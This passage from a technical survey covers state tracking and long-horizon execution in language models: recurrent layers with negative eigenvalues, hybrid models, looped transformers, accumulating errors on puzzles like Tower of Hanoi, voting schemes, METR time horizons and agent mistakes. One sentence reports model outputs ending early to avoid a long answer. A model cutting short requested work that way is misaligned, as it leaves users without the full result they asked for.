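Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, explains how this lets parallel hardware process $T$ tokens in about $\log T$ rounds. A stack of $L$ recurrent layers takes about $L \log T$ rounds, or 320 for 32 layers and 1,024 tokens. Mohri's design computes a single recurrence directly from the input and supplies the result to all the attention layers. It would take about 42 rounds in the same case, but it has less expressive power per parameter.

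A linear recurrence doesn't automatically help with state tracking. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4 and Mamba remain in TC0 because their matrices are so restricted, and both models did no better than transformers on hard permutation problems. It was an open question whether a layer with less restricted matrices would be practical in a large language model.

### How Gated DeltaNet flips a sign

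Gated DeltaNet is a linear recurrent layer that now appears in several language models. Its state is a matrix $S$ that stores values under keys, and each token supplies a new key $k$ of length 1 and a new value $v$:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$$

The number $\alpha$ makes old contents fade. The bracket removes a fraction $\beta$ of what the state holds under the key, and the last term writes the new value there. The layer reads from the state by multiplying it by a query vector.

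An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it multiplies a vector that stays on the same line. The bracket multiplies $k$ by $1-\beta$ and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. Since $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so does $1-\beta$, and the layer can keep or erase what is stored under a key but can't reverse its sign. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing $\beta$ with $2\beta$. The factor then becomes $1-2\beta$, which can go down to −1.

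That is enough for parity. Let the state be a single number that starts at 1, with no fading and nothing new written. For every 0 in the input the layer sets $\beta$ to 0, so the factor is 1. For every 1 it sets $\beta$ to 1, so the factor is −1. On 10110101, the string from the parity section, the state goes

$$1 \to -1 \to -1 \to 1 \to -1 \to -1 \to 1 \to 1 \to -1$$

and ends negative, so the number of ones is odd. One layer does this at any length, because the number never grows or shrinks. With the original factor and $\beta = 0.5$, each 1 would halve the state, and after enough ones it would round to zero whether their number was odd or even. Grazzi and colleagues proved that no other setting avoids the problem. A linear recurrent network with fixed precision can't compute parity at every length if all its eigenvalues are real and none is negative.

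With two numbers in the state, the same change makes swaps possible. For $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 1$, the two versions of the bracket are

$$\text{original: } \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{extended: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original turns the pair (7, 3) into (5, 5), while the extended version turns it into (3, 7). A single layer of the extended version can therefore follow a shell game with one swap per token. But a permutation of five objects can take up to four swaps, and the layer can make only one per token.

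Grazzi and colleagues' experiments followed this pattern. They trained Mamba and DeltaNet, the version without fading, to compute parity on strings of up to 40 bits. Allowing negative eigenvalues raised both models from chance to perfect accuracy on strings of up to 256 bits. A one-layer DeltaNet also learned S5 completely when every move was a swap. When the sequences used all 120 permutations, every model failed to get whole sequences right even at lengths below the 32 permutations used in training. Spreading each permutation over four tokens gave each layer four matrices per permutation, and a five-layer DeltaNet then handled about 50 permutations. Mamba did badly on all the S5 tests because its matrices are diagonal, so they can change the signs of entries but not swap them.

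### Olmo Hybrid and the models already in use

A recurrent state has a fixed size, so it can't store every detail of a long text, but attention can look details up in the text. Merrill and colleagues describe a task that needs both abilities. A program lists many bits, sets five variables to positions in the list and swaps the variables repeatedly. The model must then output the bit at the position stored in `a`. They proved that a hybrid model, with both recurrent and attention layers, can solve this at any length. A recurrent network alone can't store the list, and a transformer alone can't track the swaps unless TC0 = NC1. In tests with small models trained on the task, the hybrid stayed essentially perfect up to 128 swaps. A hybrid without negative eigenvalues scored 57% at 128 swaps, where guessing gives 50%.

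For their main experiment, they trained Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It closely follows Ai2's transformer Olmo 3, except that three-quarters of its layers are Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. After the researchers extended both models to long inputs by the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9% at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%.

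These gains probably don't come from better state tracking. Merrill and colleagues compared versions with about a billion parameters by how well they predicted text from test questions, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, positive eigenvalues only | 0.667 |

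Gated DeltaNet helped, but allowing negative eigenvalues, which give it the sign flip it needs for parity, made no clear difference. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their argument that a more expressive model learns more from each token. They add that Gated DeltaNet might have some advantage over transformers even without negative eigenvalues. Predicting ordinary text may also seldom require hard state tracking.

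The advantage also didn't carry over to long reasoning. After both models trained on worked solutions, Olmo Hybrid scored 55.2% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and Olmo 3 scored 57.6%. After later training to answer without a long chain of thought, the hybrid scored 10.2% and Olmo 3 scored 20.4%. The training recipe was designed for Olmo 3, so the hybrid might do as well with a recipe adapted to it.

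Several released models are already hybrids. Merrill and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, and Kimi Linear, and IBM sells its hybrid Granite 4.0 models to businesses. One attraction of hybrids is that they use less memory. At 32,000 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 megabyte, while a common type of attention layer stores 128 megabytes.

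But hybrid models don't always include the features that help recurrent layers track state. Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all leave out negative eigenvalues, and Nemotron-H uses Mamba-2, whose matrices are diagonal. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers in such models also help build the query that the attention layers use to look something up.

### Passing each token's result to the next

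The Recurrent Looped Transformer (RLT) gives up some parallelism so that each update can build on the last. Zhang and colleagues split a transformer's layers into a lower group, which processes all known tokens together, and an upper group, which processes them in order. At each token, the upper group receives its own final output from the previous token. With four lower and four upper layers, a 1,000-token text creates a chain of 4,000 sequential layer computations, although each token passes through only eight layers.

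The researchers trained small models of this kind from scratch on parity with up to 40 bits. With two of the five ways of splitting the layers, the models reached 100% accuracy on 256-bit inputs in every run, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer stayed at chance. On arithmetic modulo 5, the model with the best split got 93% of expressions of length 63 right, compared with 33% for the transformer. Removing the feedback from token to token reduced accuracy on parity and swap tracking to chance.

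All versions failed on S5 with arbitrary permutations, scoring close to the 1 in 120 expected from guessing. A single-layer recurrent network can express this task, so training for only 2,000 steps is a more likely cause of the failure than the design. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, the models also got only about 15% to 17% of answer digits right when adding 32-digit numbers.

The drawback is that even a prompt has to go through the upper layers token by token. Zhang and colleagues tried passing the result on only once every four tokens, which made training steps more than twice as fast. Accuracy on 64-bit parity was still 99%, but accuracy on 64 swaps of five objects fell from 100% to 20%.

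### One loop for each move

A model can also loop over its layers with access to the whole prompt. In *PAR* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues modified Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with 24 layers, to repeat its middle eight. They trained loop $k$ to predict the state after the first $k$ moves. After each loop, they also rescaled every vector to the size it had after the first loop, so that small changes in size could not build up.

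The table shows how often models that trained on at most 32 swaps gave the position of all five objects correctly.

| Model | 256 swaps | 512 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| RLT | 97.3% | 55.7% |
| PAR | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| The same Qwen model, writing out every state | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The comparison with RLT is uneven because Wang and colleagues used published RLT figures, which come from a much smaller model trained from scratch. Their ablations are more informative. In a related test, PAR trained on 16 moves stayed accurate at 256. Without the rescaling, accuracy broke down before twice the training length. Labelling only the final answer gave unreliable results, with one run of three staying accurate up to eight times the training length.

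PAR uses one loop per move, so 512 swaps take 512 loops, or 4,096 layers in sequence. Merging swaps in pairs would take nine rounds. Using one loop per move has an advantage in training, though, because every loop applies the same weights to the same kind of update. A longer sequence then requires only attention patterns that the model has already used. Needing new patterns was the likely weakness of the doubling methods that ordinary transformers learned.

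More loops help only if the model stops at the right one. Accuracy dropped to almost zero when it stopped a few loops away from the correct point. Wang and colleagues trained the model to signal when it had finished, and it then scored 92.9% on 512 swaps without being given the number of swaps. Larger models were less reliable. On the test with 256 moves, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 81%, but its three runs varied widely. The method also gave no advantage in finding paths in graphs, where there is no single correct intermediate state for each loop to predict.

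### Hidden steps and written ones

Models can also reason in hidden states without looping their layers over the prompt. In Coconut, a 2024 method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces the text with these vectors. A vector can carry more information than one token, but people can't read it directly.

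In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues argue that models need more serial steps because more parallel computation will not be enough for many important tasks, including physical simulation and some kinds of decision-making. Colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation, so no general shortcut can predict where they will end up. A video model that loses track of a ball when it passes behind an obstacle may therefore have to replay every collision since the ball was last visible. Liu and colleagues want researchers to report serial and parallel computation separately, and chip designers to put more effort into fast sequential processing.

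The main argument against building those steps into the architecture is that they make training harder. Liu and colleagues note that recurrence and extra depth often make the training signal less stable. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which favours serial models, concedes that they are close to a worst case for current hardware. A related problem appeared when running Olmo Hybrid, whose scores fell steeply under a standard speed optimisation. The researchers suspect that tiny rounding differences built up over successive recurrent updates. Storing the state more precisely largely fixed the problem.

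Liu and colleagues also count chain of thought as serial computation, so their argument isn't by itself a reason to adopt a new architecture. A transformer can train on the written steps in finished examples in parallel, because all the tokens are already known. Written steps can also take less compute to run than a loop like PAR's, because each written token adds only one position, while PAR reprocesses the whole prompt for every move.

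The Qwen model that wrote out every state is evidence for changing the architecture, because its accuracy fell from 100% on 32 swaps to 36% on 64 and 3% on 128. But this was one small model using one format, and Kraus and colleagues found that a better format can make written steps work at longer lengths. For tasks whose steps are easy to write down, improving the format is a much smaller change than replacing the architecture.

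## Carrying out long procedures: puzzles, step counts and accumulated error

A model that writes out its steps, or loops over them, still has to get every one right. A long procedure can therefore fail even when each step is easy and the model has all the serial computation it needs.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, and $p$ is the same for every step. Its chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is

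$$P(n) = p^n.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen chance of success $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Per-step accuracy | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 |

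In each row, the error rate is a tenth of that in the row above, and the achievable task is ten times as long. A test of single steps would barely show the change from 99.9% to 99.99%, which is why Sinha and colleagues think short benchmarks give an illusion of slowing progress. The achievable length depends just as much on the required reliability. A model that can complete 69 steps half the time can complete only about five if it has to succeed 95% of the time.

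The formula breaks down when errors cluster. Take a procedure of 100 steps and a model that gets 99% of all steps right on average:

- If every step has the same 1% chance of going wrong, 37% of runs succeed.
- If one particular step always goes wrong, no run succeeds.
- If the model misunderstands the task in one run out of 100, and gets every step wrong in that run only, 99% of runs succeed.

The formula also treats every error as final. If a model with a 1% error rate repairs nine out of ten errors before moving on, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the number of steps at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693. An early error can also make later ones more likely. That doesn't change $P(n)$, because the run has already failed by then, but it makes recovery harder in tasks that allow it.

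### Four puzzles of adjustable length

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, measured how far reasoning models get on four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a single row have to change sides by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
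- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models attempted puzzles of increasing size, and a program checked every move. They were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. It came at about 24 moves on Checker Jumping and 11 on River Crossing. Near the collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

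The number of moves doesn't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, so no single value of $p$ fits both. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, while River Crossing requires searching for a move that is safe now and useful later. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had also seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training.

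Even within Tower of Hanoi, the error rate wasn't constant. With ten disks, Claude's first wrong move typically came after about 100 moves, but with twelve disks it sometimes came before move 50. A model that applied the rule equally reliably at every move would fail at about the same point in both.

When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm in the prompt, the models did no better on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. For Tower of Hanoi, it is fair to say that the models only had to follow instructions, although the algorithm was recursive, so they had to remember which parts of it were still unfinished. The Checker Jumping algorithm was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, which leaves most of the work of solving the puzzle to the model.

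### Which objections hold

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised three objections.

One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for about 12 disks. Some outputs ended early, with a note that this was to avoid a long answer. This objection applies to the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than 12 disks. It doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, which Lawsen concedes comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop, but in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

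Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the same objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Lawsen's second objection is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the original study counted these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now use five pairs or fewer, and point out that their models already failed at three. But in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty when the boat held two people, or when it held four, even with 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person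 boat, where few sequences of moves work.

The third objection was that the models knew the solution but couldn't show it by listing moves. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran few trials, and Shojaee and colleagues, defending their ban on tools, note that programs for this puzzle are common in training data. Still, the result shows that failing to list the moves isn't evidence that a model doesn't know the method. It doesn't show that the models could carry out the method themselves, because the computer running the program does that.

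Some of the River Crossing results were invalid, but the Tower of Hanoi collapse was real, and it looks more like a failure of execution than of understanding. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with a version of the puzzle that shuffles the disk labels, so that a model can't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as expected if small random errors accumulated. Shojaee and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose its most likely token. But that setting only removes the randomness in choosing tokens, so a model can still make mistakes and will make the same ones each time.

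Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, reports that performance on Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply as disks are added.

### Execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or recall. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, naming them in that order gives totals of 12 and then 7.

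All but the smallest models tested almost always got the first turn right. Without written reasoning, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would take 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline doesn't just reflect old mistakes being carried forward. To find the cause, they rewrote the models' earlier answers:

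- When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect.
- When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. This happened even in the largest models.

Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text, so when the text so far contains many mistakes, the model is more likely to make another.

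Reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers instead of likely text, or because the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason, so the second explanation is at least part of the answer.

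In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered directly managed at most about six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean one mistake in almost 10,000 steps.

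This is good evidence that models can execute far more steps than the puzzle results suggested, but adding up a list is an easy case because a model can add the entries in any grouping, as with the sum of eight numbers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is parallelizable. A model that has to list the moves of a puzzle can't regroup them in this way when each move depends on the exact position before it.

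### A limit between 19 and 31 steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that written reasoning has a much lower limit when a task requires exact state tracking. In their main test, a model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 objects into a target order by swapping neighbours. They measure difficulty by the number of swaps in the shortest solution, which goes up to 60. Repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order solves the puzzle in the fewest possible moves, so it requires no clever search.

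Twelve models each fell below 50% accuracy at some point between 19 and 31 swaps. The table gives that point for five of them, and their accuracy on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps. The last column shows results when the models could call a program that finds an exact solution.

| Model | 50% point | Written reasoning | Told the correct number of swaps | With a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
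| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 18.4% | 22.1% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 24.6% | 29.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28.3% | 34.2% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 93.1% |

Across all twelve models, results ranged from 17% to 42% with written reasoning and from 76% to 94% with the solver. The 50% point is only a rough guide to ability, since Llama 3.3 70B has a later one than GPT-4o but solved fewer of the long puzzles.

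Guo and colleagues found that a constant error rate didn't fit the results. They propose that errors become more likely as the chain grows, which for GPT-4o gives an error rate at step $i$ of

$$\epsilon(i) = 0.02 + 0.001\,i.$$

The chance of a flawless chain of $m$ steps is then at most

$$\exp\!\left(-0.02\,m - 0.001\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 50% at 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2% per step, accuracy wouldn't fall to 50% until about 35 steps. The formula matches GPT-4o's accuracy of 78% at 10 swaps and 34% at 30, but Guo and colleagues chose the formula's numbers to fit those results, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

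*The Deterministic Horizon* attributes the rising error rate to attention, which spreads over more text as the chain grows, and concludes that the architecture sets a limit. A 2026 thesis with the same main title goes further and says one can compute this limit from a model's architecture before deploying it.

This limit can't come from what transformers are able to express. The theorems on chain of thought show that a transformer with suitable weights can follow any number of swaps if it writes down the row after each one. Guo and colleagues' capacity theorem doesn't explain the limit either, because it allows a single layer to distinguish about $2^{18{,}425}$ states, while a row of 16 objects has only about $2^{44}$ orders.

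The ceiling would therefore have to concern what models can learn, and the evidence for that is thin:

- Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions of the shortest possible length, which raised its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. They acknowledge that one small model and one dataset can't separate a limit on capacity from a lack of data.
- Attention did become more spread out as chains grew, and accuracy fell at the same time. But by their own calculation, the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They didn't measure the process that they think explains the rest.
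- The 50% point grew roughly with the square root of a model's width. That trend rests on four models, and a formula based on the total number of parameters fits them equally well.

Other results are evidence against a general ceiling at this length. In work by He and colleagues, small transformers handled 128 permutations by writing out their steps. Guo and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those models' 50% points are lower bounds. In the same tests, o3-mini did better than the larger o3. Prompt format also affects the results. A more modest reading is that these twelve models, used in this way, became unreliable after a few dozen exact updates.

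In the comparison with tools, the solver does all of the searching and state tracking, so the model only has to describe the puzzle correctly and copy the answer. The model still failed 6% to 24% of the time because it made mistakes in formatting and copying. The results strongly support using a solver for these puzzles, because it improved accuracy at every length tested, including short puzzles where written reasoning usually worked.

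### A million moves without an error

A model can also complete a very long procedure without a solver if another program divides up the work and checks for disagreements. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, is small and isn't a reasoning model, although it wrote a short analysis of each move before answering.

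Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the position of every disk, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. The model returned the next move and the new position, and the program passed both to the next call. The prompt therefore never grew and never included a record of old mistakes.

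For each move, the program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers agree, the correct answer wins a race to a lead of $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If $p$ is 99.9%, the chance of making a million correct moves without voting is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per step.

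The calculation assumes that errors on the same move are independent, which wasn't always true. Move 10,241 took 18 votes because the model repeatedly read one of the stacks from the wrong end, taking disk 14 to be on top when disk 2 was. To reduce such errors, the program threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, including any answer whose position didn't contain each disk exactly once. Long, confused answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for short ones.

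Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The current position and the previous move contain everything the model needs to choose the next move, so each move can be a separate task. Each move also has one correct answer, and a program can tell whether two answers match. In many real tasks, a step may depend on details from much earlier, and two good answers may look quite different. Someone also has to supply the strategy and decide what counts as a step, as Meyerson and colleagues did for the puzzle.

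Voting quickly becomes impractical as steps get larger. If one call had to produce $m$ moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all $m$ moves matched, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with $m$. Meyerson and colleagues did let the model split up a task itself, but the task was multiplication, which still has exact answers to vote on. With voting on both the split and the answers, the model got every five-digit by five-digit problem right and about 95% of six-digit ones.

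### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting makes matters worse if the most common answer to a step is wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this problem in Checker Jumping. They gave the model the optimal strategy and used a separate call for each move, as Meyerson and colleagues had. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move, so voting could correct its mistakes. On Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. The newer GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on longer puzzles. One such move is enough to stop every run, as in the example where one step of 100 always fails.

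The hard moves mostly differed between models, so they don't seem to be inherently difficult. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models, but they tested looking ahead instead, which can reveal that a plausible move leads to trouble. When a model gave conflicting answers for a move, their system prompted it to continue for eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before. The system discarded continuations that contradicted moves already made and counted the rest as votes for the next move.

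| Model and puzzle | One move at a time, with voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 13 checkers per colour (195 moves) | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 checkers per colour (323 moves) | 0% | 80% |

Both models ran at low reasoning effort and without tools. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had failed at 24 moves, although they had to find the strategy themselves and write the whole solution in one response. Lookahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves. It also takes much more computation, so the system used it only when answers disagreed. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, lookahead never runs.

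## Agents that plan and act over many steps

Claude Opus 4.5 fell below 50% accuracy at 27 swaps in Guo and colleagues' swap puzzles. Yet METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the same model would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. Those tasks involve far more than 27 steps, many of which depend on earlier ones.

### What a time horizon measures

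METR's estimate is a time horizon, a measure that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time $t$. One way to write such a curve is

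$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The paper used new, harder tasks because METR's earlier set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

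The 27 hours describe how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. Nor can a user safely hand over any task shorter than 27 hours. As METR (2026) points out in a note on the measure's limitations, some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. The curve gives the task length for any success rate $s$:

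$$t_s = h\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing tasks of just under seven hours and a 98% chance of completing tasks of 33 minutes. The true figures depend on the model, and METR warns that its data are too sparse to fit the curve at very high success rates.

The 50% success rate is also an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same small chance of error at every step, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. A task's content therefore matters at least as much as its length, and METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen.

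The individual estimates are imprecise as well. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### Where the long chain goes

METR's tasks contain serial dependencies. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. But an agent debugging a system doesn't have to keep track of the system's state internally, as the models had to with the row of objects in the swap puzzles.

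When the agent edits a function, it saves the new version in a file. The file is external state, a record of the task's current condition kept outside the model. After 200 edits, the agent can open the file and read the result instead of working through all 200 changes in order.

Code can also do the serial work. A program can update an account balance a million times, with each update depending on the last, without error. The agent only has to write the loop, which is a few lines long however many times it runs. Guo and colleagues' models did much better with a solver for the same reason.

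Tests can keep an agent's errors from accumulating. When a model tracks a list of swaps, one wrong swap usually spoils everything after it. But if a test fails after an agent's fortieth edit, the agent can fix the mistake before making the forty-first edit. This works only if the test can detect the mistake and the agent runs the test and acts on the result.

### A database migration, step by step

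Suppose an online shop stores a delivery address with each of its two million orders. It wants to move the addresses to a separate table, so that several orders can share one address. An agent could do the work in seven steps:

| Step | What the agent can read | What it still has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the database | Column names, row counts, sample orders | Nothing yet |
| 2. Write a migration program | The program | What it will do to unusual orders |
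| 3. Run it on a copy | Error messages and the new table | Nothing, for this copy |
| 4. Compare the copy with the original | Every address that differs | Whether the comparison covers everything that matters |
| 5. Run it on the live database | The rows as they are now | Which orders will change before it finishes |
| 6. Switch the shop to the new table | Errors after the switch | Whether other programs still use the old column |
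| 7. Delete the old column | The remaining data | Whether anyone will need what it deleted |

Processing the two million rows is the easy part because the agent can retry. If the program stops at step 3 because 312 orders have no address, the agent reads the error message, changes a line and starts again with a fresh copy of the data. A wrong prediction at step 2 wastes a few minutes.

At step 5, a customer may correct an address just after the program has copied it, which leaves the old address in the new table. The agent doesn't have to predict such changes if it makes the shop save every change in both places until the switch and then compares the two. Step 6 is harder because a tax report that reads the old column once a month may fail three weeks after every test has passed. The agent could search for programs that use the column, if it has access to all of them. A mistake at step 7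 can't be corrected unless there is a backup.

Whether the agent plans every step before acting also matters. Suppose it writes all the database commands before running any, and an early command swaps the names of the billing and delivery columns. Each later command must use the names that will be current when it runs, so writing the plan becomes a variable-tracking problem. If the agent runs one command at a time, it can list the current columns before writing the next command.

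### Agents that act on an old state

Mistakes of this kind also occur on a much smaller scale. In an experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), an agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. It saw at the start which files were locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a message named a file whose lock had just switched, but didn't give the new setting. To work out whether a file was locked, the agent had to start from a known value and flip it at each switch, which is a tiny parity problem. The whole history stayed in the prompt.

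When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a log or report file involved a locked file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%. Three switches can't need more layers than such a model has, so the errors probably reflect what it had learned to do in a single forward pass.

Mouseli and Moayedi then tested whether the agent's own notes could replace fresh reasoning. The notes helped while they were accurate. But when a note listed a file as unlocked and a later message reported a switch, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when it had no notes. Reasoning reduced the 31 to 21, and in all 21 the same file had switched before. Numbering the messages roughly halved these errors, which suggests that the model had confused the new switch with an old one.

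An accurate table of all the locks didn't help as much as the model's own reasoning. Agents may therefore need to reason about what external state implies for their next action, even when that state is accurate. Both models in the study were small (8 and 9 billion parameters), and larger ones might make better use of a table.

Agents also lose track on longer and more realistic tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work on a computer screen, found that agents forgot information from early in a task if they had kept it only in their reasoning, and failed to correct some errors they had noticed. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes a "clean-slate" bias, in which agents assume, without checking, that an environment is empty or in its default condition. In the migration, an agent with this bias might create an address table when one already exists.

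### Which of these failures are serial

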